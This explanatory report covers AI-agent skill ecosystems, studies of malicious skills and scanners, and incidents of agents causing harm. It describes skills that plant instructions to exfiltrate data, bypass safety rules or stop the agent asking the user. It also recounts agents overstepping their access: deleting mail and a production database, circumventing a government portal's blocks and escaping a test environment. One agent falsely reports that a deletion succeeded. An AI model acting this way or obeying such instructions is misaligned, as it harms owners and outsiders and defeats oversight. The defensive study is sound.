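Chang and colleagues at Cisco ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw and examined it with Cisco's Skill Scanner, which reported nine problems, two of them critical and five of high severity. One critical problem was an instruction to send data, without the user noticing, to a server that the skill's author controlled. The other was an instruction to bypass the agent's safety guidelines and run the command without asking. The researchers called the skill "functionally malware" and concluded that OpenClaw had failed the test.

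This result comes from one skill, and Cisco used the same blog post to announce the scanner. The post doesn't name the model that OpenClaw was running, and the choice of model could have affected the result. So the test shows that OpenClaw could carry out a malicious skill's instructions, but not how often it would.

The finding about the skill's popularity may be more useful to an ordinary owner. The skill had reached first place in the registry because somebody had inflated its ranking. People often choose software that many others use because they assume somebody would have noticed a problem, but that assumption fails if a developer can fake the users.

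### What 157 malicious skills did

For the most careful study of malicious skills, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two community catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. These catalogues list skills that developers have put on GitHub, mostly for coding agents such as Claude Code. The researchers did not collect any from ClawHub.

The researchers narrowed the collection in three stages:

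1. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or fetching code from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 also read the instructions for attempts to manipulate the agent. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords as bait, and recorded what it did to files and the network. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
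3. Two researchers independently compared each skill's behaviour with its description. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the original collection.

One author had made 85 of the 157 add-ons from a single template, each impersonating a different brand. The template included an assurance that users' credentials were "never transmitted", but it also installed a command that fetched and ran outside code.

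Of the malicious skills, 110 ran code from elsewhere, usually to steal credentials. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions instead, and eight did both. One skill for the messaging service Slack banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. An owner who relied on the agent to check with them would have lost that protection without knowing it.

The researchers found 532 of the 632 flaws they catalogued, or 84.2 per cent, in the instruction files, and 8.5 per cent in scripts. They rightly conclude that tools which inspect only code will miss most of the problem. Only 209 of the 632 flaws fit the patterns the study counts as instruction-level attacks, which work by persuading a model. At least 323 of the flaws in the instruction files were therefore of other kinds, such as a command to download and run a program. These may be easier to find than a subtly worded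 sentence, provided somebody checks the instruction files.

Liu and colleagues treat their total as a minimum. They re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9 per cent were attacks they had missed, which would add about 80 attacks to the total if the sample was typical. A further 93.2 per cent contained triggers that the 60-second test had not set off. The paper doesn't establish how many of those were malicious, so the true total could be far higher. The researchers also didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

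The catalogues have since removed all 157 skills, which the researchers cite as independent confirmation that their labels were correct. This is fairly weak evidence, because a catalogue loses little by removing a skill that someone has reported as malware.

### Why the counts differ

The Hacker News (2026) reported that an audit by Koi found 341 malicious skills in early 2026. Koi attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The other six used different methods. A later source that gives 335 as the total is probably counting only the campaign.

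*ClawHavoc*, a report from the Chinese security company Antiy, dates Koi's discovery to 1 February and gives its own, much larger total. The table compares the main counts.

| Date | Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Liu and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 | Two catalogues other than ClawHub, with malicious behaviour confirmed in tests |
| About 1 February | Koi | 341 of 2,857 | Every skill then on ClawHub |
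| 2 February | VirusTotal | 314 | One ClawHub account |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 of over 10,700 | ClawHub after further growth and scanning |
| Undated | Antiy | At least 1,184 | All malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub |
| June | *MalSkillBench* | 703 | Samples collected from ClawHub for a benchmark |

Koi's count more than doubled in about two weeks, but the malicious share fell from 12 per cent to under 8, because ClawHub grew even faster. Unit 42 also cites the security company Bitdefender's estimate that about 17 per cent of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed by early February carried malicious code. Those skills may not have been typical of the whole registry.

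Antiy's total is higher partly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy attributes 677 of the skills it counted to hightower6eu, the same account that VirusTotal had examined. The counts therefore depend heavily on how active a few attackers were, and removing one account could quickly change the malicious share.

Liu and colleagues found a much lower rate, but they looked at an earlier date and counted a skill only if there was evidence that it behaved maliciously when run. Their result therefore doesn't show that other catalogues were safer than ClawHub. People also cite a figure of about 26 per cent, as Cisco does in its post, but it comes from research that counted skills with at least one potential weakness. Many of those weaknesses could have been honest mistakes.

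These totals don't measure an owner's chance of installing a malicious skill, because they count skills on offer rather than installations. Someone who uses two skills from a developer they know faces a much smaller risk than someone who tries every new cryptocurrency tool. ClawHub has also changed since February, when it began scanning skills with VirusTotal, as The Decoder reported.

### What is new compared with npm and PyPI

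Programmers have for years installed strangers' code from public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Attackers have used both to distribute malware, and many of the tricks on ClawHub are copied from those attacks. Koi found 29 skills with names similar to "ClawHub", meant to catch people who mistyped it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 74.8 per cent of malicious PyPI packages had reached users, so even an established registry does not guarantee safety.

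The main novelty is that an agent follows a skill's documentation. A package manager such as npm does not act on the instructions that accompany a package, and a programmer who finds "do not tell the user" in them can delete it, but an agent may obey it. This also makes a malicious skill easier to write. Liu and colleagues compare the effort to writing a phishing email rather than finding and exploiting a software flaw.

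They also argue that skills are unusual in starting with the user's full permissions. This distinguishes them from phone apps, which the operating system confines, but less so from npm packages, which can often run with the rights of whoever installs them. The greater danger is what the agent can already reach, such as a logged-in mailbox, and how long the skill keeps influencing it. *MalSkillBench* describes skills that, once activated, make every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the owner never uses the skill again.

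Many agents also use connectors, programs that link them to services such as GitHub or a database. Developers usually call these MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced. The Russian magazine Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026) reports that researchers at OX Security submitted a harmless test connector to 11 marketplaces and that nine accepted it.

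Many connectors come from npm or PyPI and depend on dozens of other packages. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a connector that the security company Corelight had set to a fixed version. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages, although nobody had changed its settings. An attacker who compromised one of those packages could have reached the connector without changing its code. In June 2026, malware on PyPI targeted MCP-themed packages and tried to steal keys for AI coding assistants.

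Attackers can also take over a skill from its original maintainer. The security company AIR told Help Net Security that it had found 925 such skills in active use (*Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026).

### When the agent chooses the add-on

The agent, rather than its owner, can also choose which add-on to install. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP". The request doesn't name a package, so the model supplies a name, and the harness downloads and starts that package.

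Glow Labs, the research arm of a security company, studied transcripts of real coding sessions in which AI agents installed unsafe connectors. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reported the results in November. In one example, the agent installed an old demonstration connector for GitHub made by Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own. The old connector's project page warns that it will receive no more security updates. The model appears to have taken the name from its training data, which predates many changes that matter to users.

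Glow studied only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned connector, so the study can't show how often agents do this. In 98 per cent of those sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the outdated name itself, and in the rest the user had asked for it. The problem appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

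These connectors came from one of the best-known companies in AI and were not malicious, but nobody was fixing them any more. Glow found four serious flaws, the worst in a connector that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to run any command on the computer through this connector. The programmer would have approved only web browsing, but the harness would treat that approval as covering the attacker's command. Glow had seen no real attacks using the flaw.

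The maintainers told Glow that they had archived the browser connector in May 2025 and would not repair it. They said they would consider adding a warning on npm, but a warning does not stop people or agents from installing a package. npm lets owners withdraw a popular package only if it has one owner, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. The old GitHub connector, with six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week, does not qualify.

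Telling the agent to check before installing may not be enough. In one session, the agent looked the package up on npm and found a notice that it was deprecated, but installed it anyway and never told the user.

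## Harm done by an agent without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage even when everyone involved means well, and removing every malicious skill and blocking every planted instruction would not prevent this. Usually the owner's instruction leaves something open, or it drops out of the text that the model reads, and the model guesses what to do. If the guess is wrong and the agent has enough access, the harness carries it out. The owner loses more if no one can undo the action.

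### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue had told her agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it lost that instruction in compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same routine had gained her trust by working on a test inbox for weeks.

With Yue's instruction gone, the model still had an overfull inbox and the general aim of tidying it, so it treated old mail as safe to delete. This did harm only because the agent also had permission to delete mail. Yue had asked for suggestions, which required only read access, so the agent had more access than it needed from the start.

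Yue noticed quickly but could not stop the agent by messaging it. The screenshot that Willison reproduced shows her asking at 6.00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes, finally in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all its processes there. A stop message sent by chat is only more text for the model, and has no effect unless the model reads it in time and acts on it.

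IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's reply when the director confronted it: "I violated it. You're right to be upset." The agent also promised that this would not happen again. Language models produce apologies easily, and the promise could affect later sessions only if the agent saved it among its standing instructions, which the model might still not follow.

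Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails. The commands in the screenshot moved mail to the trash, where most mail services keep it for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover much of it. The public account of the incident, including compaction's role, is based on her own posts and screenshots.

### The PocketOS database

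PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that an AI agent had taken about nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live one its customers rely on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers test changes.

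According to Crane, the trouble began when a credential in the staging environment did not match, a situation for which he had given no instruction. Botcrawl reports that the agent searched files unrelated to its task, found a token for Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion was apparently meant to clear the mismatch, but the agent deleted the wrong volume, which held the production data and the recent backups.

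Crane's company had limited the task to staging but had not limited the agent's access to match. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the company had not realised the token allowed such deletions. An agent that can read a folder can use any working password or key it finds there, so it may have access to much more than the accounts its owner has connected. A new employee might have found the same token, but most people would ask a colleague before deleting a volume to fix a login problem.

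Yue had three minutes to try to stop her agent, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. The backups did not help at first because Railway's interface deleted them along with the database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of data were gone. Crane and Railway later said that the data had been recovered, so the lasting damage was a disruption of about 30 hours. The headline matched what people knew at the time, but a reader who saw only that would overestimate the loss.

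Railway's confirmation supports the claim that data disappeared and came back. The account of why the agent did it is weaker, because part of it comes from the agent's own written "confession", and The Verge advises readers to treat such details with caution. A model asked to explain its conduct writes a plausible explanation from the text available to it, which may not match the actual cause. Crane blamed his suppliers, but he had some interest in doing so because his company had left the token where the agent could read it.

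Opus 4.6 is the same model that 2,000 people failed to trick into revealing secrets in Irarrázaval's email challenge. Its resistance to manipulation did not protect PocketOS, because nobody was trying to manipulate the model.

### Jack Luo's dating profile

*Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report printed in The Star, describes an OpenClaw agent set up by Luo, a computer science student who "wanted to explore its capabilities". Luo said he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent also joined MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners, and began screening candidates for him. Luo said the profile it had written did not reflect who he was.

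Luo had asked the agent to join platforms, and a dating site for agents is a platform, so it is debatable whether the agent disobeyed him. But it guessed wrong about what he had in mind. A friend given the same errand would have asked before creating a dating profile for him, because a dating profile tells strangers something personal about his life.

Narrower access would have helped Yue and PocketOS, but it would have helped Luo less. He had asked the agent to open accounts in his name, and it didn't need a password to anything valuable to do that. He could delete the profile, but he couldn't undo other people having read it. The harm to him was slight, since he had no matches by the time of the report. His own word is the only evidence of what he told the agent.

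A model whose photos appeared on the site without her consent fared worse. The Taipei Times (2026) version of the report says they were used for "June Wu", the third most wanted profile, with nine matches. A person may have picked the photos deliberately, so the profile is poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. Still, it shows that an agent can harm people who haven't installed one.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

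Incidents like these become known because somebody posts about them, and few people post about an agent that tidied an inbox correctly. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is more systematic, but it does not measure the failure rate either. The researchers wanted to know which failures were possible, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

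Researchers ran six OpenClaw agents in February 2026, four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and storage that lasted between sessions. The agents had email accounts, and their owners and other people could message them on a Discord chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The paper contains eleven case studies, plus five more in which the agents mostly resisted, for example by refusing to forge an email's sender.

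The table sorts the main failures by what set them off.

| What the agent did | What set it off | Did it take a hostile person? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a non-owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine | A researcher invented an urgent deadline | Yes |
| Disclosed its owner's social security and bank account numbers | A researcher asked for whole emails, not for the numbers | Yes, or a nosy one |
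| Deleted the files holding its memory and settings | A researcher posed as the owner in a new private chat | Yes |
| Wiped its own email set-up | A non-owner pressed it to delete one message | No, a persistent one was enough |
| Left two background programs running with no end point | A researcher asked it to keep watching a file | No, though the request was designed to cause a loop |
| Named six researchers in a public post without asking them | It wrote up its first week of sending emails | No |
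| Answered the same emails over and over | Its owner told it to check email and respond when appropriate | No |

Researchers therefore provoked most of the dramatic failures. The email wipe shows that an agent can make serious mistakes even when asked politely. A researcher confided a made-up password to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so after some prodding it proposed resetting the whole account. It asked the researcher twice for confirmation before going ahead, but did not ask its owner, whose mail set-up the reset would destroy.

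Ash then reported that the secret was gone, but the agent's owner could still see the email in the mail provider's web interface, because the reset had affected only the local copy. The researchers found similar false reports in several other cases. An owner who supervises an agent mainly by reading its summaries would have no reason to doubt such reports.

The unprovoked failures were milder. The agent sent repeated replies because its instruction did not define when an email counted as dealt with. Yue's inbox agent similarly had to decide for itself what was clutter. The owner spent several days rewording the instruction before fixing the problem by restricting the agent to unread messages. The public post was a worse breach because it exposed people who had not consented. An angry researcher later used it to pressure Ash into agreeing to leave the server.

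Shapira and colleagues also report that their agents rarely used the scheduling features that would have let them act alone, and kept asking people for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. People initiated most of what the agents did. This may partly explain why there were few unprovoked failures. It also means the study provides little evidence about agents that work through the night on their own.

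### The dispute over the guardrails

As described earlier, Steinberger complained that the researchers had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails and used no sandbox, so their results were not what users get by default. He added in a post on the OpenClaw blog that they ran it "in sudo mode", meaning with administrator rights. The paper supports some of these claims.

He is right about the guardrails. In the revised web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues now call the set-up "homebrewed" and write that, "in contrast to the default settings", the agents had unrestricted access to the command line, no limits on which tools they used and the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The set-up also did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which include not letting untrusted people message an agent.

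He overstates his case on administrator rights, because only some of the agents had them. The February version of the paper already disclosed this, along with the unrestricted command line. It lacked the comparison with the defaults, so readers couldn't tell how far the agents' abilities differed from those in an ordinary installation.

Every agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which kept it away from the researchers' computers. In his remark about sandboxing, Steinberger presumably meant OpenClaw's own sandbox, which would have confined the agent further. But neither kind of isolation protects a mailbox that the owner has connected on purpose, and several of the worst failures involved such a mailbox.

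His complaint is partly justified as a criticism of the press. In *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, Tangermann mentions the virtual machine and quotes OpenClaw's documentation on having one trusted operator, but doesn't say that the researchers had lifted the default restrictions.

Steinberger's objection applies most to the failures that depended on strangers being able to message the agent directly, such as the impersonation of an owner on Discord. An owner who keeps an agent private and follows the recommendations would be much less exposed to these. The objection applies less to the other failures, because an agent needs no administrator rights to answer the same email repeatedly, publish somebody's name or report a deletion that did not happen. It needs only an email account and a place to post, and giving an agent access to these is among the main reasons people install one.

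### Agents from known laboratories

An agent from a large company that tests its models before release can still do harm in a situation the company didn't test. A user alarmed by OpenClaw might prefer such an agent, and PocketOS was already using one, with a model from Anthropic and a harness from Cursor. Both are established companies whose customers know where to complain, but neither could have tested the agent in a folder that happened to contain a Railway token with more power than its owner knew.

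The most prominent case of an AI laboratory's agent exceeding its task became public on 23 September 2026, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* dates the access to 18 June. The agent was researching public medical spending, on which the portal publishes figures. When the site blocked it, the agent got around the blocks and opened files that were not public.

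The harm to patients appears to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models accessed patient records, but conceded that they "took actions we did not intend". According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregate statistics, not medical histories or bank details. OpenAI and the government both had reasons to play the incident down, but their accounts are consistent. Australia was still checking whether the agent had affected three other government health sites.

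Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but it may be more useful to describe this behavior as a result of training. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that tries another route when a page fails to load is doing its job well. The same persistence does harm, even without a malicious instruction, when the obstacle is a refusal rather than a fault. The PocketOS agent treated a credential that did not work as a problem to get around, and the Australian agent that booked a gym class removed the person ahead of its owner in the queue.

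It is not clear whether the Medicare agent was a product in ordinary use or part of a test, as Asianet Newsable noted when the breach became public. OpenAI said in its statement that its models had been trying to look up answers, which could describe either.

Other incidents disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. In July OpenAI revealed that many of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Ukrainian summary, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Laboratories sometimes remove safeguards in such tests to find out what a model can do, so these cases are a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do anything similar. The PocketOS deletion and the gym booking are closer to what a customer would experience, though each is a single incident.

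Testing by a well-known developer does not always keep such conduct away from outsiders. At Hugging Face and in the Gemini case, dangerous conduct reached other companies' systems during the very tests meant to reveal it beforehand. The people affected can at least approach a known developer. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI reviewed what its models had done, and Albanese could speak to its chief executive directly. If the developer is anonymous, the people its agent harms may get neither a review nor access to anyone responsible.

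Even so, OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. It sent the notice to a public mailbox. The agency's systems had not detected the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

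## Checking agent software before it is used

An owner can look for many of these problems before giving an agent any passwords. A thorough check would go through seven steps:

1. List the parts and what each can reach.
2. Read the code and the instructions.
3. Scan them with automated tools.
4. Run the software in isolation with dummy accounts.
5. Test it on ordinary and hostile inputs.
6. Commission an outside audit.
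7. Repeat the checks after updates.

Some of this takes an evening, while an audit is out of reach for almost any individual.

Suppose a piano teacher who uses OpenClaw wants to add a skill that reads her calendar and emails invoices to her pupils' parents. She knows nothing about the skill's author.

### Listing the parts and their permissions

The teacher would list the model, the harness, the skill and anything the skill downloads, with their versions and the accounts and folders each can reach. This takes only time, and it can reveal access that the task doesn't need. An invoicing skill has to read a calendar and send mail, but it has no reason to delete mail or open her photographs. A list like this would have shown that Yue's agent could delete mail when its task required only reading it.

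The list won't reveal what the software does with its access, and it may be hard to complete because few skills declare what they need. *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, a press release for ClawSecure's own auditing service, reports that 99.3 per cent of skills have no permissions file. An independent study, Xiong and Zhang's *After the Party* (2026), searched the skills on ClawHub for signs of privileged actions, such as running commands or reading passwords. Only 450 of the 153,986 signs it found came from a formal declaration, and the rest came from the wording of the files. ClawHub now gives every skill a card showing what the skill does and where it came from, a feature OpenClaw introduced with Nvidia.

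Where a skill comes from matters because some catalogues only link to its files. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from three catalogues and GitHub. The installation tools of two catalogues, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, fetch each skill from its author's GitHub page. If the author renames their account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put different files at the same address. The researchers found 121 skills open to this takeover, one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the names to keep attackers out. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which makes such a takeover less likely.

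### Reading the code and the instructions

The teacher can read a skill's instructions without knowing how to program. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1 per cent of ClawHub's skills, so more than half should contain no scripts. She would look for an unfamiliar address, an extra download, or an instruction to hide something from her. She might still miss a harmful instruction that sounds like routine office work.

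A user who can't program needs a programmer to check a skill that contains a script, and even a programmer would struggle to check the harness. Xiong and Zhang counted 16,832 changes to OpenClaw's code in May 2026, up from 2,151 in December. At one minute per change, a reviewer would need about 280 hours to read all of May's.

Automated tools can help with reading code, but those designed for ordinary web applications don't fit agents well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* reports on flaws found in February by the security vendor Endor Labs, which warned that traditional tools cannot identify problems in the path from the language model to the agent's tools. Traditional tools treat whatever a stranger types into a web form as dangerous, but in an agent the model's output can be just as dangerous, because a planted instruction may have shaped it.

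Reading also can't reveal code that the skill will fetch next month, or how a particular model will interpret the instructions.

### How much scrutiny ClawHub's skills receive

Many owners will skip the reading and hope that somebody else has done it. Xiong and Zhang's study is the best evidence on whether anybody has. They copied ClawHub's entire public catalogue on 22 June 2026 and reconstructed its contents on 20 March. The catalogue grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in those three months, although new listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May.

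Of the skills listed on ClawHub in June, 77.86 per cent had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 per cent had a comment. A star doesn't show that anyone examined the skill. The median skill had been downloaded 515 times, so a skill could collect hundreds of downloads without any written public feedback. ClawHub later stopped showing comments, so new users cannot read the few that people wrote.

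Of the readable skills, 85.06 per cent contained signs of at least one privileged ability. The most common were running commands, at 58.08 per cent, and using the network, at 57.06 per cent. These figures probably overstate what the skills do, because the researchers searched for patterns in the text, and a web address could count as a sign of network access. They have not yet checked the search against skills labelled by hand. Even if the true share is much lower, a great many skills involve serious powers and have no visible sign of review.

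Downloads and stars are a poor substitute for checking a skill. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including these two, predicted which skills would still be listed three weeks later. None did so consistently. In the full June catalogue, for example, skills with more downloads were more likely to remain, but among skills created by 20 March, those with more downloads were less likely to remain. This is only indirect evidence about safety, since developers withdraw skills for many reasons and a harmful skill may stay listed. There were also few disappearances to predict, because 97.54 per cent of the June listings were still there in July.

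### Three scanners and two human reviewers

ClawHub displays results from three scanners: one that uses a language model to read the skill, a static-analysis tool that inspects the files without running them, and VirusTotal, the antivirus service described earlier. An owner can see all three results for free, so scanning is the cheapest check after making a list.

All three scanners produced a usable result for 61,990 of the skills listed in June, and they disagreed on 23,702 of these, or 38 per cent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner was the only one to flag 15,874 skills. Most flags were mild. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

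Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, because each checks for different things. Xiong and Zhang therefore had two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience in software security, each examine a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers followed the same written rules, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each skill. They flagged 69 skills and passed 111.

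A flag meant that a skill raised a definite concern, for instance about privacy or money, that warranted human review. It did not mean that the skill was malicious. Reviewers were not supposed to flag a skill just for having sensitive abilities if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate.

Of the skills that reviewers judged problematic, the language-model scanner flagged 61.06 per cent, VirusTotal 25.11 per cent and the static-analysis scanner 21.67 per cent. The reviewers' judgements imply that 24.16 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged also warranted review.

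These low scores partly reflect VirusTotal's purpose. An antivirus program searches for malware, and it may be right to pass a skill that a reviewer would flag for careless handling of customers' addresses. But an owner who sees a reassuring result on a skill's page may not know what kind of problem the scanner checks for.

The rates also come from a small and unusual set of skills. To make sure the reviewers examined the same files that had been scanned, the researchers kept only skills whose latest version matched an archived copy from 20 March, file for file. This left 276 of the 61,990 skills, less than half a per cent, and the researchers drew the 180 from those 276. The rule excluded every skill published or updated after 20 March, although 63.25 per cent of the June listings dated from March and April. The researchers weighted their results to represent the 276 skills, not the whole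 registry.

With so few skills, the margins of error are wide, and the language-model scanner's true sensitivity for this pool could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 70 per cent. The published rates also imply that the reviewers thought about 39 per cent of the pool deserved a flag. That is far above any credible estimate of how many skills are malicious, so the reviewers were using a broad definition. Other reviewers might have used a stricter or looser one.

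The scanners may have improved since, as OpenClaw has announced that Tencent's AIG now also checks every upload. Authors can also adapt their skills to evade a particular scanner.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the teacher picks a skill at random from 1,000, of which 100 have a problem that warrants review. Before any scan, her risk is 10 per cent. If p is the share of skills with a problem, s the scanner's sensitivity and c its specificity, the risk that remains after the scanner passes a skill is

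p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The top line is the number of problem skills the scanner misses, and the bottom line is the total number of skills it passes. The language-model scanner passes 39 of the 100 problem skills and about 732 of the 900 good ones. For all three scanners, the table uses the rates that Xiong and Zhang measured.

| Scanner | Specificity | Problem skills passed | All skills passed | Remaining risk | Good skills flagged |
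|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 81.28% | 39 | 770 | 5% | 168 |
| Static analysis | 95.38% | 78 | 937 | 8% | 42 |
| VirusTotal | 84.54% | 75 | 836 | 9% | 139 |

So the best scanner halves her risk, and the other two barely change it. The language-model scanner also flags 168 good skills and 61 problem ones, so almost three-quarters of its flags are false alarms.

Both results depend heavily on the assumed 10 per cent. If only ten skills in 1,000 had a problem, the risk after a clean result from the language-model scanner would be about half a per cent, but 97 per cent of its flags would be false alarms. Problems were much more common in the pool that the researchers studied. There, a skill passed by this scanner, the best of the three, still had about a 23 per cent chance of warranting review. The figure for skills that all three had passed was about 24 per cent, so requiring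 three clean results did not lower the risk.

A flag is a good reason for the teacher to read the skill more closely or choose another, but the remaining checks are still worth doing after a clean result.

Automated checks also wrongly flag honest authors' skills. Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog this spring that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automated system had wrongly flagged as suspicious. These numbers don't give an error rate, because authors who never noticed the flag, or gave up, did not appeal. But if honest authors are often flagged, users will learn to ignore the warnings.

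### Reading a flag in context

A skill that runs commands on a server may look alarming by itself, but less so as part of a well-documented project for managing servers. Scanners usually scan only the skill, not the project it belongs to.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many flagged skills still look suspicious when compared with the project around them. They sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner (at high or critical severity) and their own GPT-5.3-based scanner had flagged, and could copy the GitHub project for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and a selection of its code. Only 15 skills, or 0.52 per cent, remained suspicious.

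This suggests that most of those flags were false alarms, but the evidence is weaker than the tiny percentage makes it seem. To save money, the researchers showed the model at most three code files per project and 100 lines of each. They also acknowledge that an attacker can write an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill. Two people checked 18 of the projects by hand and found no malicious ones, but that could easily happen even if one project in ten were malicious. The study also left out skills on ClawHub, where the best-known malware campaign took place, because they have no GitHub project to compare.

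The result is also consistent with Xiong and Zhang's, because the two studies asked different questions. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for suspicious projects, while Xiong and Zhang's reviewers looked for skills that somebody should examine. Those can include skills by honest developers, such as one that handles bank details carelessly. Together, the studies suggest that many skills should be examined but few belong to projects set up to do harm.

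This kind of check cost about one US cent per skill, so Skills.sh could check all 79,735 skills it listed for about $770. That cost need not deter a large registry. The teacher can do a rough version herself by finding the project the skill belongs to, if there is one, and considering whether an invoicing skill fits it.

### A trial with dummy accounts

Running a skill shows what it does, which may differ from what its author wrote. The teacher could install it on a spare computer or a virtual machine, connect a new email account, and invent three pupils with lessons and fees. She could then ask it for three invoices and check the sent folder for extra recipients and the calendar for changes.

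She would also try a hostile input, such as a note in one pupil's lesson with instructions for AI assistants to send the full list of pupils to a second address of her own. If the list arrives there, a stranger's note could steer her agent too. If nothing arrives, she should try again with different wording, since one failed attempt is only weak evidence that the agent is safe.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, built a more elaborate version of this test, called SkillVetBench. A language model first reads the whole skill and scores it from 0 to 3 on five risks:

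- how easily outside text could redirect the skill;
- how sensitive the data is that it can reach;
- whether anyone can undo its effects;
- how far the harm from an attack would spread;
- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills.

The researchers then install suspicious skills on an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox. They give the agent ordinary and hostile requests and record the commands it runs, the files it changes and the network connections it makes. They call a skill malicious only if they can trace a recorded harmful action to it.

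They report that some simpler methods missed up to 89 per cent of the malicious skills in their benchmark, largely because the harm lay in written instructions or in how several parts worked together. In the sandbox, the confirmed attacks were concentrated in tools that can run commands, write files, install other skills or start new processes. Tools that could only read accounted for almost none of the attacks, even though the agent used them often. An owner with little time could therefore start by checking whether a skill needs any of the more powerful tools.

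One test involved a skill for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. After a hostile exchange, the agent set up ten scheduled jobs in 29 seconds, each due to run every minute. Such jobs can keep running after the conversation ends. Someone reading the skill might have guessed that this could happen, but the test recorded it happening. This shows that an attacker could misuse the skill, but not that its author meant any harm.

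The sandbox stage has two weaknesses. It ran only skills that both the language model and a marketplace scanner had flagged, so it could not catch a skill that either had passed. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model than most owners would use in 2026. A newer model might refuse some of the hostile requests, but it might also complete a complicated attack that the older one could not.

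A trial can miss problems if it is too short or too small. Liu and colleagues watched each skill for 60 seconds and missed triggers that needed longer, and Yue's agent behaved well until it worked on a full-sized inbox. The teacher might run hers for two weeks with 40 invented pupils, which would cost little money but mean waiting to use it. She probably lacks the expertise to monitor every file and connection, but a registry or a large employer can pay for it.

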